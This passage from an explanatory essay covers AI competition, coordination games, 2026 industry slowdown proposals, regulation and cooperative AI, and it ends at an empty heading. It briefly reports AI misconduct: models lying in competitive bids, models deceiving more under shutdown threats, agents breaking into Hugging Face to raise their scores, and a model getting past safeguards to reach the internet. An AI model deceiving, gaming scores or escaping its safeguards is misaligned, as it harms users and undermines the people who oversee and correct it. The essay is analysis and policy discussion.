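A high rate of lying does not by itself show that competition causes it. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. In the single-round version, the models told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, without permission to deceive and before they had learned anything from competing. When the researchers allowed deception and let the models revise their strategies after a session, one model, Qwen3-Max, raised its win rate from 12 to 56 per cent and told more lies in its bids. But the share of sessions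 with at least one falsehood was already so high that it had little room to rise.

The kind of pressure also matters. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models played games, and none of them deceived when the only stakes were winning or losing. When the instructions threatened them with shutdown, Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived in 27 per cent of cases and Qwen-3-235B in 42 per cent, while GPT-4o never did. Companies facing bankruptcy might also behave worse than companies that only want a larger market share, but a threat in a prompt is weak evidence about companies.

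### Markets that punish dishonesty

Dishonesty is less profitable where someone can punish it, but the buyers in *Toolflation* could hardly protect themselves. They saw no reviews, prices or vendor names, and they did not remember from one question to the next which tools had failed them.

In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for karma, the points Reddit users award to posts. The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and the two that made the most finished last, with a quarter or more of their choices ending in removal. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices. Competition therefore favoured the better-behaved agents, at least on a site that removes harmful material. But punishment did not improve the behaviour of the agents in the middle. A market like this works by replacing bad agents, which takes time,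 and those agents do harm in the meantime.

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for markets where the platform can't check whether a product description is true. The platform sees only complaints, and some of those come from customers who are simply mistaken. It lowers a seller's reputation by

c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)

and applies no penalty when the complaint rate is below τ. The threshold τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints, and c sets the overall severity. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because customers check their claims less carefully and so complain less often when they are misled. In the simulation, λ was about 3.6 and τ about 7.5 per cent. A seller with a perfect reputation therefore lost 4.6 times as much for the same excess of complaints as one with no reputation left.

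The merchants invented far fewer features when lying reduced their sales, on every model the researchers tested. But they also needed a short message each time their reputation fell, prompting them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Stating the rule in their instructions did not produce the same reasoning. The economic theory behind such penalties assumes that sellers notice why they are losing money, which a language model may not do.

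Competition can also hurt the competitors. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five AI-run firms sold the same product for a simulated year, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. Each firm started with 500 units of cash and paid 2 a day in overheads, so one that sold at cost would run out of money after 250 days. The firms failed to restrain their price-cutting, and some went bankrupt. The bankruptcy rate depended on both the model and the market, and models with special training did better than leading models without it. But restraint isn't always good for the public, because firms that all learn to keep prices above cost might look like a cartel to their customers.

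These experiments measure lies, prices and harmful posts in artificial markets that last at most a simulated year. They don't test whether competition makes people give up control. They do suggest that competition does less damage where someone can set and enforce rules. A shopping platform can lower a dishonest seller's ranking, and a website can remove a harmful post. Governments can regulate rival AI companies, but rival governments would have to restrain one another because no higher authority can do it for them.

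## Can competitors and governments agree to restrain the process?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In such a dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did.

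### The restraint game

In this invented example, two AI companies compete for a market worth 100. Each can restrain itself, by taking time to test its systems and keeping people in charge of them, or it can race. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it takes 80 and leaves the other 20. Racing also creates a risk of a catastrophe that makes the whole market worthless. The risk is 20 per cent if one company races and 40 per cent if both do. Multiplying a company's share by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives its expected payoff:

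| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| **A races** | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B holds back, A gets 50 by holding back too and 64 by racing. If B races, A gets 16 by holding back and 30 by racing. Either way A gains 14 by racing, and so does B. Although neither has misjudged the risk, both race and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding back.

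A penalty changes the best choice if it costs a racing company more than 14 on average. A fine just above 14 is enough if the regulator catches every violation. If it catches only one in ten, the fine must exceed 140, which is more than the entire market is worth, so the company couldn't pay it. A rule that binds both companies therefore depends on inspectors being able to detect who is breaking it.

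Verification can help even without a regulator, because it lets a company promise to hold back for as long as its rival does. Suppose payoffs build up evenly over time, and A cheats until B finds out and starts racing too. A earns at a rate of 64 before the discovery and 30 afterwards. Cheating beats restraint only if A can hide it for more than about 59 per cent of the race.

The companies might also restrain themselves out of fear. The example so far assumes that a company loses only its market share in a catastrophe. If its leaders also expect to die, and count that as a further loss of more than 70, restraint becomes their best choice whatever the other company does. Shulman's argument that powerful governments would step in to prevent extinction relies on a similar fear.

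Real competitors are rarely equal. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race between a leader and a follower. The model has four outcomes: both pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being exploited, or the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In the model, the follower stops racing to catch up if it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting off its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect.

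All these calculations leave out anyone who isn't a player. In gradual disempowerment, much of the loss falls on employees and citizens, so it hardly appears in the companies' payoffs. Two companies with a perfectly enforced agreement could avoid the accidents that would ruin them both and still replace people with AI as fast as they can.

### Rules for everyone and rules for a culprit

After an accident, governments tend to regulate whoever caused it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to raise their scores. A government could have fined OpenAI or ordered it to isolate its tests better. Either might have prevented a second break-in, but every other company would still have had the same reason to hurry.

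Some rules give companies less reason to skip safety measures. Under a common safety floor, such as a security standard that every company must meet before it trains a large model, no company gets ahead by skipping the work. If every company must also keep humans involved in decisions, as under the approval rule in the freight example, none gets ahead by leaving them out. A limit on pace sets a minimum time between steps, so a company that rushes its checks still has to wait.

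A rule's scope matters as much as how it works. A minimum standard for *frontier models*, the most capable ones, delays the arrival of more capable AI and gives people longer to prepare. It doesn't stop a freight firm from replacing its managers with a model that passed every test. To affect that decision, a rule has to cover businesses that use AI.

### What the companies did in 2026

Until February, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the restraint game, the old policy committed Anthropic to accepting 16 if its rival raced, while the new one allowed it to race and get 30. In January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had considered slowing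 down fundamentally impossible because authoritarian states would carry on, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). The old promise had never bound any other company, and such a promise is hard to keep when the race is close.

The signatories of the July statement asked for tools that would make slowing down possible later, but they didn't promise to slow down either. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported complaints that the industry wanted Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. In the game, a company that stops alone may get the worst payoff, so someone could make this request sincerely. But a company could also have offered to slow down if named rivals did, and the statement contains no such offer.

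OpenAI has twice paused some of its work in response to its own incidents, but neither pause required rivals to do anything. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. In September, it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position.

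On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all leading companies slow the growth of AI capabilities. In 2023, he had thought pausing made little sense because models were still too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because he feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

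His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the company had agreed on its own to outside monitoring but made slowing down depend on everyone else.

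Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

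Evaluators could make an agreement to slow down enforceable because they would see what a company is training and how it uses its newest models, though they don't slow anyone down by themselves. Anthropic has started working with some evaluators. thezvi's critical commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If companies can hide their most valuable work, evaluators may miss the cheating they are there to detect.

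By November, Anthropic was slowing down on its own after all. It postponed its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of development, by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its security and alignment work were not good enough by then. It was also trying out a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay and other measures as first steps towards the legislation he wanted.

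The delay didn't bind Google, which had released four frontier models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reported that Anthropic had launched two frontier models of its own earlier that month. In Freedom Bunker's account, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is therefore a real sacrifice, but a small one compared with the year or two he hoped to gain.

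### Can good behaviour pay for itself?

The restraint game alone does not explain why Anthropic delayed anything. Amodei's explanation is that safety can attract people and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice.

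In the example, restraint becomes the best choice if it earns a company more than 14 in recruits, customers and reputation. It seems to earn something. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, although a broker also began recommending them that day. But even if a company benefits from six weeks of caution, it may not benefit from a year. thezvi also objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race towards more powerful AI as well as one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade if even the best current practices are inadequate.

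On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and requiring proven safeguards before each increase. They also asked for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. But as UA.News pointed out, they didn't describe the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this differently, and a limit would be hard to enforce if each company could choose its own method.

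### A voluntary accord and a telephone line

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord covers more companies than Anthropic's promise did, and Amodei counts it as support for embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it may be embarrassed but faces no other penalty. None of these provisions limits the pace of development or requires companies to keep people in their jobs.

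A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, along with further talks. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. Diplomats call arrangements like the incident channel *confidence-building measures*. Fujimoto and Benz explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that these reduce danger through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. The channel could stop a malfunction from becoming a war, so it would be useful in Critch's story of two hostile monitoring systems. It doesn't directly slow either country's AI companies, but it might do so indirectly if reports of serious incidents made both governments more afraid. In the Leuven model, that change ends the follower's sprint.

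### Laws already on the books

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding and applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so competitors in that market face the same minimum requirements. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

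California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company competing for a market worth many billions would hardly notice such a fine, so the law depends mainly on publicity. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one document and work from another.

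Both laws mainly target dangerous models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a frontier model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Production Web might never cause such an incident. The EU's definition is broader and includes harm to "society as a whole", but it still ties the risk to what particular models can do. The EU Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, once those duties apply. This oversight resembles the freight firms' approval step, but it protects the applicant and doesn't reserve any work or decisions for people.

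Federal AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist it.

### A speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for such a bill, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. They would also have to accept government-approved testing and admit embedded evaluators. Authorities could block training or deployment if a model were too dangerous or its safeguards too weak for its abilities. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the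 next generation.

The waiting period acts most directly on a control loop. Amodei wants to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Suppose each generation takes 180 days and the rule adds a 90-day wait. In 1,080 days, a company completes four generations instead of six. If automation shortens the work to 30 days per generation, the same wait reduces the total from 36 generations to nine. The rule therefore interferes little with today's pace and much more with a runaway one. It would work less well if companies did most of the research during the wait with older models, which the rule doesn't restrict.

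The wait would apply to every company at the frontier, so it passes the replacement test, and no American competitor would gain by ignoring the wait unless it could do so secretly. The wait would restrain AI development much more than the replacement of people by AI. A company with no interest in building frontier models could keep automating its management, perhaps with models already on sale.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build such systems first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful companies can build AI safely. A ban would protect people better from systems nobody could control. But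 much less powerful systems could automate most of the economy, so gradual disempowerment could also continue under a ban.

### When cooperation looks like a cartel

If competitors agree to release fewer products or delay them, antitrust authorities will normally suspect a cartel. That suspicion is reasonable because each generation of models costs more to build than the last, so an agreed slowdown could save the companies a lot of money while their customers wait. UA.News cites a Semafor editor for the argument about savings, and reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

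Antitrust law may also discourage cooperation that has little to do with prices or output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources as ways for companies to reduce catastrophic risk. He warns that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when the benefit is demonstrable, and argues that US policy can make room for such work without abandoning its core principles. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers a coordinated, verified pause, which antitrust law might prevent.

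The boards in Critch's story ran into the same obstacle when they tried to agree on slowing automation. An antitrust exemption could let companies negotiate, but unless it was narrow and someone supervised the talks, it would also let them fix prices or divide markets. A law that limits the pace of automation avoids most of this problem because the companies don't have to agree. It also covers companies that would have stayed away from the talks.

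### Who writes the rules?

Anthropic would help shape the legislation and then compete under it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom. But Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that expensive requirements will crush new companies and protect established ones. It also questions the evaluators' independence. Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

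These are reasons to examine a law's details, especially which companies it covers. A 90-day wait that applies only to frontier companies burdens the leaders most and doesn't affect start-ups. The same wait applied to every developer, or an audit costing millions, could favor the leaders over start-ups, as critics fear. Amodei says the rules should apply only at or near the frontier but leaves regulators to define it, as UA.News notes, so the provision that matters most for regulatory capture is still undecided.

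Public attention makes it harder for an industry to capture its regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is following the argument over AI and is mostly wary of the industry. When a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting leaked in October, one of its main lobbyists publicly promised changes, including to the part on whether federal rules override state law. Amodei has since said that federal law should be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. These responses show that criticism can move a powerful company, though the final bill may still be unfair.

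### Countries with looser rules

In version 1c of the Production Web, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose significance. A country can reduce this pressure by regulating what companies sell within its borders, wherever they are based, as the EU does. A company that moves abroad must then still follow the rules or give up that market. This works for a large market but does little about exports, and companies in a country with looser rules might not need access to that market if they have enough automated customers at home.

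AI development may be easier to contain than its use, since few countries have the chips and expertise for frontier models. But according to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new generation of American models had to wait 90 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. That is a worst case, because followers learn partly by copying the leader and would probably slow down too. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls on chips during negotiations. The New Indian Express objects that this plan would have the United States slow down and pull further ahead at the same time, and that its emphasis on chips overlooks the follower's fear described in the Leuven model.

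An agreement with China would need verification, and arms control has worked largely because it covers objects that inspectors can measure. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned only one of two missiles that looked identical from outside, so their experts built equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the missiles apart. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. Satellites can't help much either. According to the New Indian Express article, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. According to the same article, the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance.

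The first limits rivals can agree on will therefore probably cover things they can observe, such as reported incidents or the number of chips in a building. These are indirect measures of what matters. A limit on chips could slow AI development, but neither government could use it to check how many of the other's officials had handed their decisions to software.

### Restraint that creates a ruler

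A regulator strong enough to stop every AI company could, in the wrong hands, cause a catastrophe by itself, even if legislators created it to prevent one that no single agent would cause. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's article that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government could use its power over training to favour loyal companies. It could also exempt its own army and police, and then have more capable AI than anyone else in the country.

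Legislators can limit this danger as they limit other powers. Amodei wants authorities to follow defined procedures before they block a model, and leaving states free to pass stricter laws would keep some of the power outside Washington. Courts could hear appeals, and the rules could bind government systems as well as private ones. Each safeguard also gives a company another way to delay enforcement. But a power to block models is less dangerous than a power to own or operate them, because a regulator that can only block models doesn't get a superhuman AI system of its own, whereas a single national project would have one.

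The danger is greater if officials stop depending on the public, or if oversight rests with the kind of small expert body that worries Clark. A regulator whose staff use AI advisers to judge AI systems might lose its independence while keeping its legal powers.

### Making AI systems pay for harm

Courts already penalise companies for harm without anyone having to agree on a pace of development. But a court first has to find out who caused the harm, and AI makes that difficult. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person who lets an AI system speed up a home internet connection. Dozens of AI agents from several companies join in, and one of them uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist.

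Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents act through "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which could own property, sign contracts and appear in court. AI systems would run each A-corp, but identifiable people would have to own it and be listed in a public registry. Every official action would carry a digital certificate, so investigators could trace it to an A-corp and its owners. Owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. A court could also take the A-corp's money and computing power, which its AI managers need for whatever goals they have. The managers would therefore have a reason to obey the law and supervise the other AI systems they employ, even if they had no interest in lawfulness itself.

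Market demand alone wouldn't make everyone register. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, some agents will lie about their identity, and some customers prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require registration for AI agents that take significant actions, and to make businesses check for it. Businesses that didn't could share liability for the harm. Arbel and colleagues expect countries to recognise one another's A-corps eventually, as they do with ordinary companies, and think that large countries acting alone would give others a reason to follow.

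Liability would work well against fraud, break-ins and accidents. It passes the replacement test, because the next A-corp faces the same liability as the last. But replacing a worker is not a legal wrong, and neither is outbidding a household for land. An A-corp could take part in gradual disempowerment for decades without causing any harm that a court would recognise. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, since he doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety.

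A-corps might even speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, whereas A-corps exist to hold assets that AI systems control. The proposal also relies on competition to improve A-corps, since badly run ones go bankrupt and efficient ones survive. Critch warned about this control loop, and here AI systems would run the competing firms from the start.

Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that A-corps would hasten disempowerment by comparing them with the alternative. Without A-corps, there is a good chance that the profits of automation will go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, perhaps with less economic damage than when they tax people, because AI systems may not work less when taxed more. People would still vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or allow only A-corps with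 good records to grow.

A registry of taxable companies does look better than a handful of AI monopolies. It would also supply some of the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues want, such as how much of the economy AI systems run. But a country could have the registry and the liability while still limiting what AI systems may own, and Arbel and colleagues don't compare their proposal with that option. They also assume that voters will keep enough power to tax and restrict the most productive organisations in the economy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that power weakens as the state comes to depend on A-corps for revenue.

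## Can AI systems be designed to cooperate for people's benefit?

Two companies that would both prefer to slow down may still race if neither can check what the other is doing or bind itself to an agreement. Some researchers want to build AI systems that can make and keep such agreements. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls this field *cooperative AI* and defines it as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

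The paper lists four things that cooperation requires. Agents need to understand what others want and can do, communicate despite reasons to lie, and make commitments that others can rely on. They also need institutions, from informal norms to courts, that make cooperation worthwhile. In one example, a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. A second car would make room if it could be sure that the first would keep crossing and not stay in the second car's lane. Both would gain, but the first car has no way to make a believable commitment to keep crossing.

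Andrew Critch proposed a similar programme in the 2021 debate over the Production Web story, which he said showed a need for research on multi-agent learning, social choice, fairness and transparency. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* trains several AI systems by trial and error in a shared environment. *Computational social choice* designs procedures that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Fairness research develops constraints on how a system treats different people, and transparency research develops ways for outsiders to see how the system reaches its decisions.

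Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, expected companies to use most multi-agent learning research to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might endanger society. He saw the most promise in getting separately trained systems to cooperate in competitive conditions, because this could prevent fleets from entering conflicts that harm bystanders. He also worried that organisations relying heavily on AI could become opaque to one another and so find it harder to cooperate.

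### A promise that depends on the rival

In the restraint game, two AI companies each had an expected payoff of 50 if both held back and 30 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 64 and the other got 16. Suppose company A promises to hold back whatever B does. B then races and gets 64, so the promise only hurts A. But if A commits to holding back if and only if B does, B has to choose between 50 and 30, so it holds back.

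Dafoe and colleagues point out that a conditional commitment by just one player can solve the prisoner's dilemma, provided the other player believes it. Better information doesn't help, because both players already know everything relevant.

B has a reason to doubt the commitment, because once B is holding back, A could get 64 by racing. A therefore needs a *commitment device*, which penalises A for breaking its word or prevents it from doing so. This might be a reputation that A needs to keep, a trusted third party that makes the decision, an enforceable contract, or tamper-proof hardware. For example, a program might control a company's largest computing cluster and release it for a new training run only if the rival has started one.

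The program would need reliable information about the rival. Let p be the chance that A's monitor reports racing when B really is racing, and f the chance of a false alarm when B is holding back. If A races whenever the monitor reports racing, B's expected payoffs are:

B races: 30p + 64(1 − p) = 64 − 34p

B holds back: 16f + 50(1 − f) = 50 − 34f

B does better by holding back if p − f is greater than 14/34, or about 0.41. A monitor that catches 60 per cent of racing and gives false alarms 10 per cent of the time meets this condition, but one that catches 90 per cent and gives false alarms half the time doesn't, because B is often punished even when it holds back.

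Companies may keep monitors out to protect trade secrets, a concern that has already limited outside evaluators' access. Dafoe and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let people allow one narrow use of their information while keeping it otherwise private. Medical researchers could use them to analyse many people's health records without seeing any individual record. Similar methods might let a company prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing how its model works, though someone would still have to check that the company had no undeclared second cluster.

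Conditional promises can also involve many parties. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The promise takes effect only once enough states have made it, so no state takes a risk by joining early. AI companies could likewise promise to slow down once enough of their competitors had signed.

A conditional commitment acts directly on the control loop, since a company no longer gains by being the only one to race. The commitment also survives a change of chief executive if the device stays in place. A new competitor that never signed could still disrupt the arrangement, so the parties would need a rule for newcomers.

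### The same device can extort

Company A could instead commit to hold back only if B holds back and gives A 15 of its 50. B would get 35 by agreeing and 30 by refusing, so it has a reason to agree. The risk of catastrophe falls as much as before, but A takes most of the gain because it committed first.

If both companies make such demands at the same moment, neither gets what it demanded and both race. The hair-trigger threats in the flash-war counterexample are commitments of this kind, and there a miscalculation starts a war. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some of the abilities agents use to cooperate are closely related to those they use to coerce. An AI system that is very good at making binding commitments could therefore be dangerous unless something limits the threats it can make, such as a standard contract with an equal split.

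### Two systems that are nearly aligned

A commenter on the debate imagined two AI systems that each give 90 per cent of their weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. In this scenario, each system has learned its best response to the other, and their ruthless competition leaves the Earth uninhabitable.

As an invented example, suppose that each of two systems gives a weight of 0.1 to its own resources and 0.9 to human welfare. Each can take 10 units of resources from the other, but doing so reduces human welfare by 1 unit. By its own standard, a system that does this gains 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, whatever the other does, so both do it. The resources they take from each other cancel out, human welfare falls by 2 units, and each system ends up 1.8 worse off by its own standard than if neither had taken anything.

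A conditional commitment not to grab resources would prevent this, but so would slightly better alignment. If the weight on resources were 9 per cent instead of 10, grabbing would no longer be worthwhile. On these numbers, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy could reasonably say that the problem was misalignment. But if a grab brought in 20 units instead of 10, engineers would have to get the weight below about 4.8 per cent, while the same commitment would still work. Cooperation is therefore most useful where the rewards for competing are large and alignment is good but hard to improve.

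### Whose preferences?

An AI system that serves many people has to combine what they want, and there may be no obvious way to do it. Suppose that three equally large groups of voters ask an AI system to choose between banning driverless lorries, taxing them and leaving them alone:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ban | Tax | Leave alone |
| Group 2 | Tax | Leave alone | Ban |
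| Group 3 | Leave alone | Ban | Tax |

Making an AI system more obedient doesn't resolve Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle. For example, three groups might disagree about whether to ban lorries, tax them or leave them alone. Two of the groups prefer a ban to a tax, two prefer a tax to leaving the lorries alone, and two prefer leaving them alone to a ban. Whatever the system chooses, a majority would prefer another option. If it compares the options two at a time, whoever sets the order can determine the result.

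Critch expects such problems to become urgent once AI aligned with individual users is widely sold. He thinks society will become harder to understand and events will move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms will have to hold other algorithms accountable. These algorithms would have to follow broadly acceptable principles, which he calls an "algorithmic social contract". He thinks computational social choice is far from ready to supply one, though he considers existing legal norms much better than the replacements many computer scientists naively suggest.

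In the comments under Critch's 2020 article, Kosoy suggested that the most natural way for AI to benefit everyone is a system designed to collect and combine everyone's input, a kind of AI direct democracy. She thought it would be hard to get the same result from AI systems that each serve a single user. If there were only a few of these systems, anyone who hijacked the interface would have enormous power. People would also have to work out for themselves how to combine everyone's preferences into instructions, and a flaw in their method could do great damage because a powerful AI would pursue the flawed result so effectively. Christiano thought AI direct democracy was an unlikely way to reach a good outcome, and probably an undesirable one if it meant replacing the state with an AI procedure.

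### Could aligned AI do this work later?

Kosoy thought Critch's case for cooperative AI had merit, but she objected that if engineers can align an AI system with its user, the user can ask it to design a more cooperative successor. She also argued that uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same.

The restraint game supports her up to a point. A small chance of meeting a cooperator can make conditional restraint worthwhile, but only if the systems can recognise each other reliably. A system that always races gets 30 against any rival that races or holds back conditionally. A system that holds back conditionally also gets 30 against a racer, but 50 against another of its own kind. If one rival in twenty is of that kind, switching from always racing to conditional restraint gains 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average.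 However, the system loses 14 each time it mistakes a racer for a cooperator and holds back alone. Since nineteen rivals in twenty are racers, switching leaves it worse off on average if it makes that mistake with more than about 7.5 per cent of them.

Carl Shulman was also sceptical of technical work on multi-agent learning, because smart, aligned systems could do it themselves. He thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI.

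Christiano wanted to improve human institutions directly. In his comments on Critch's article, he pointed out that companies and governments can use AI that is aligned with them, and that AI systems representing people can take part in markets and democracies. He favoured preparing those institutions for AI and making AI better at tasks that help guide society, but he didn't think computer scientists were the best people for this work. In 2021, he added that bargaining among reasonably aligned AI systems would be very similar to bargaining among people. If so, whatever helps existing institutions coordinate should also help with AI.

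Critch disagreed that the two kinds of bargaining would be so similar. Another commenter suggested it might be worth finding out, because experiments with learning agents could reveal a damaging form of coordination between AI systems that a specific regulation might then prevent. Critch also thought technical inventions such as blockchain-based contracts could improve cooperation between people. These contracts show the parties each other's strategies and carry them out automatically, though he didn't claim that blockchains would save the world.

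Critch's main argument against waiting for future AI systems to work out social choice is that people who haven't studied it themselves can't easily tell whether the systems' answers are reasonable. He also prefers to build systems that fit safely into society from the start, rather than build ones that don't and hope they realise that their users want them to change.

He also argues on political grounds that research has to come before the law that requires its use. Companies can easily dismiss a demand for safer technology as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years of research away, but this is harder to do if the methods already exist.

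A hypothetical timetable shows how both sides can reason well and still disagree. Suppose aligned AI arrives in year 0 and takes two years to design a workable agreement, which governments take another three years to adopt. In year 4, companies become too dependent on automation to turn back, so the agreement takes effect a year too late. If people had designed it in advance, it would have taken effect in year 3. But if AI advisers could also persuade governments to adopt the agreement within a year, it would take effect in year 3 without any advance work.

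Kosoy and Shulman's argument depends on capable, aligned AI arriving while people can still use its advice. Christiano's depends on institutions adapting quickly enough once they have AI to help them. Critch expects a dangerous period in which companies already use AI widely but nobody has agreed how the systems should deal with one another. Later AI could probably do much of the mathematics. It would have more trouble making up for lost time in setting standards, passing laws and building trust between rivals, so these seem better reasons to begin early.

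### Copies that fail together

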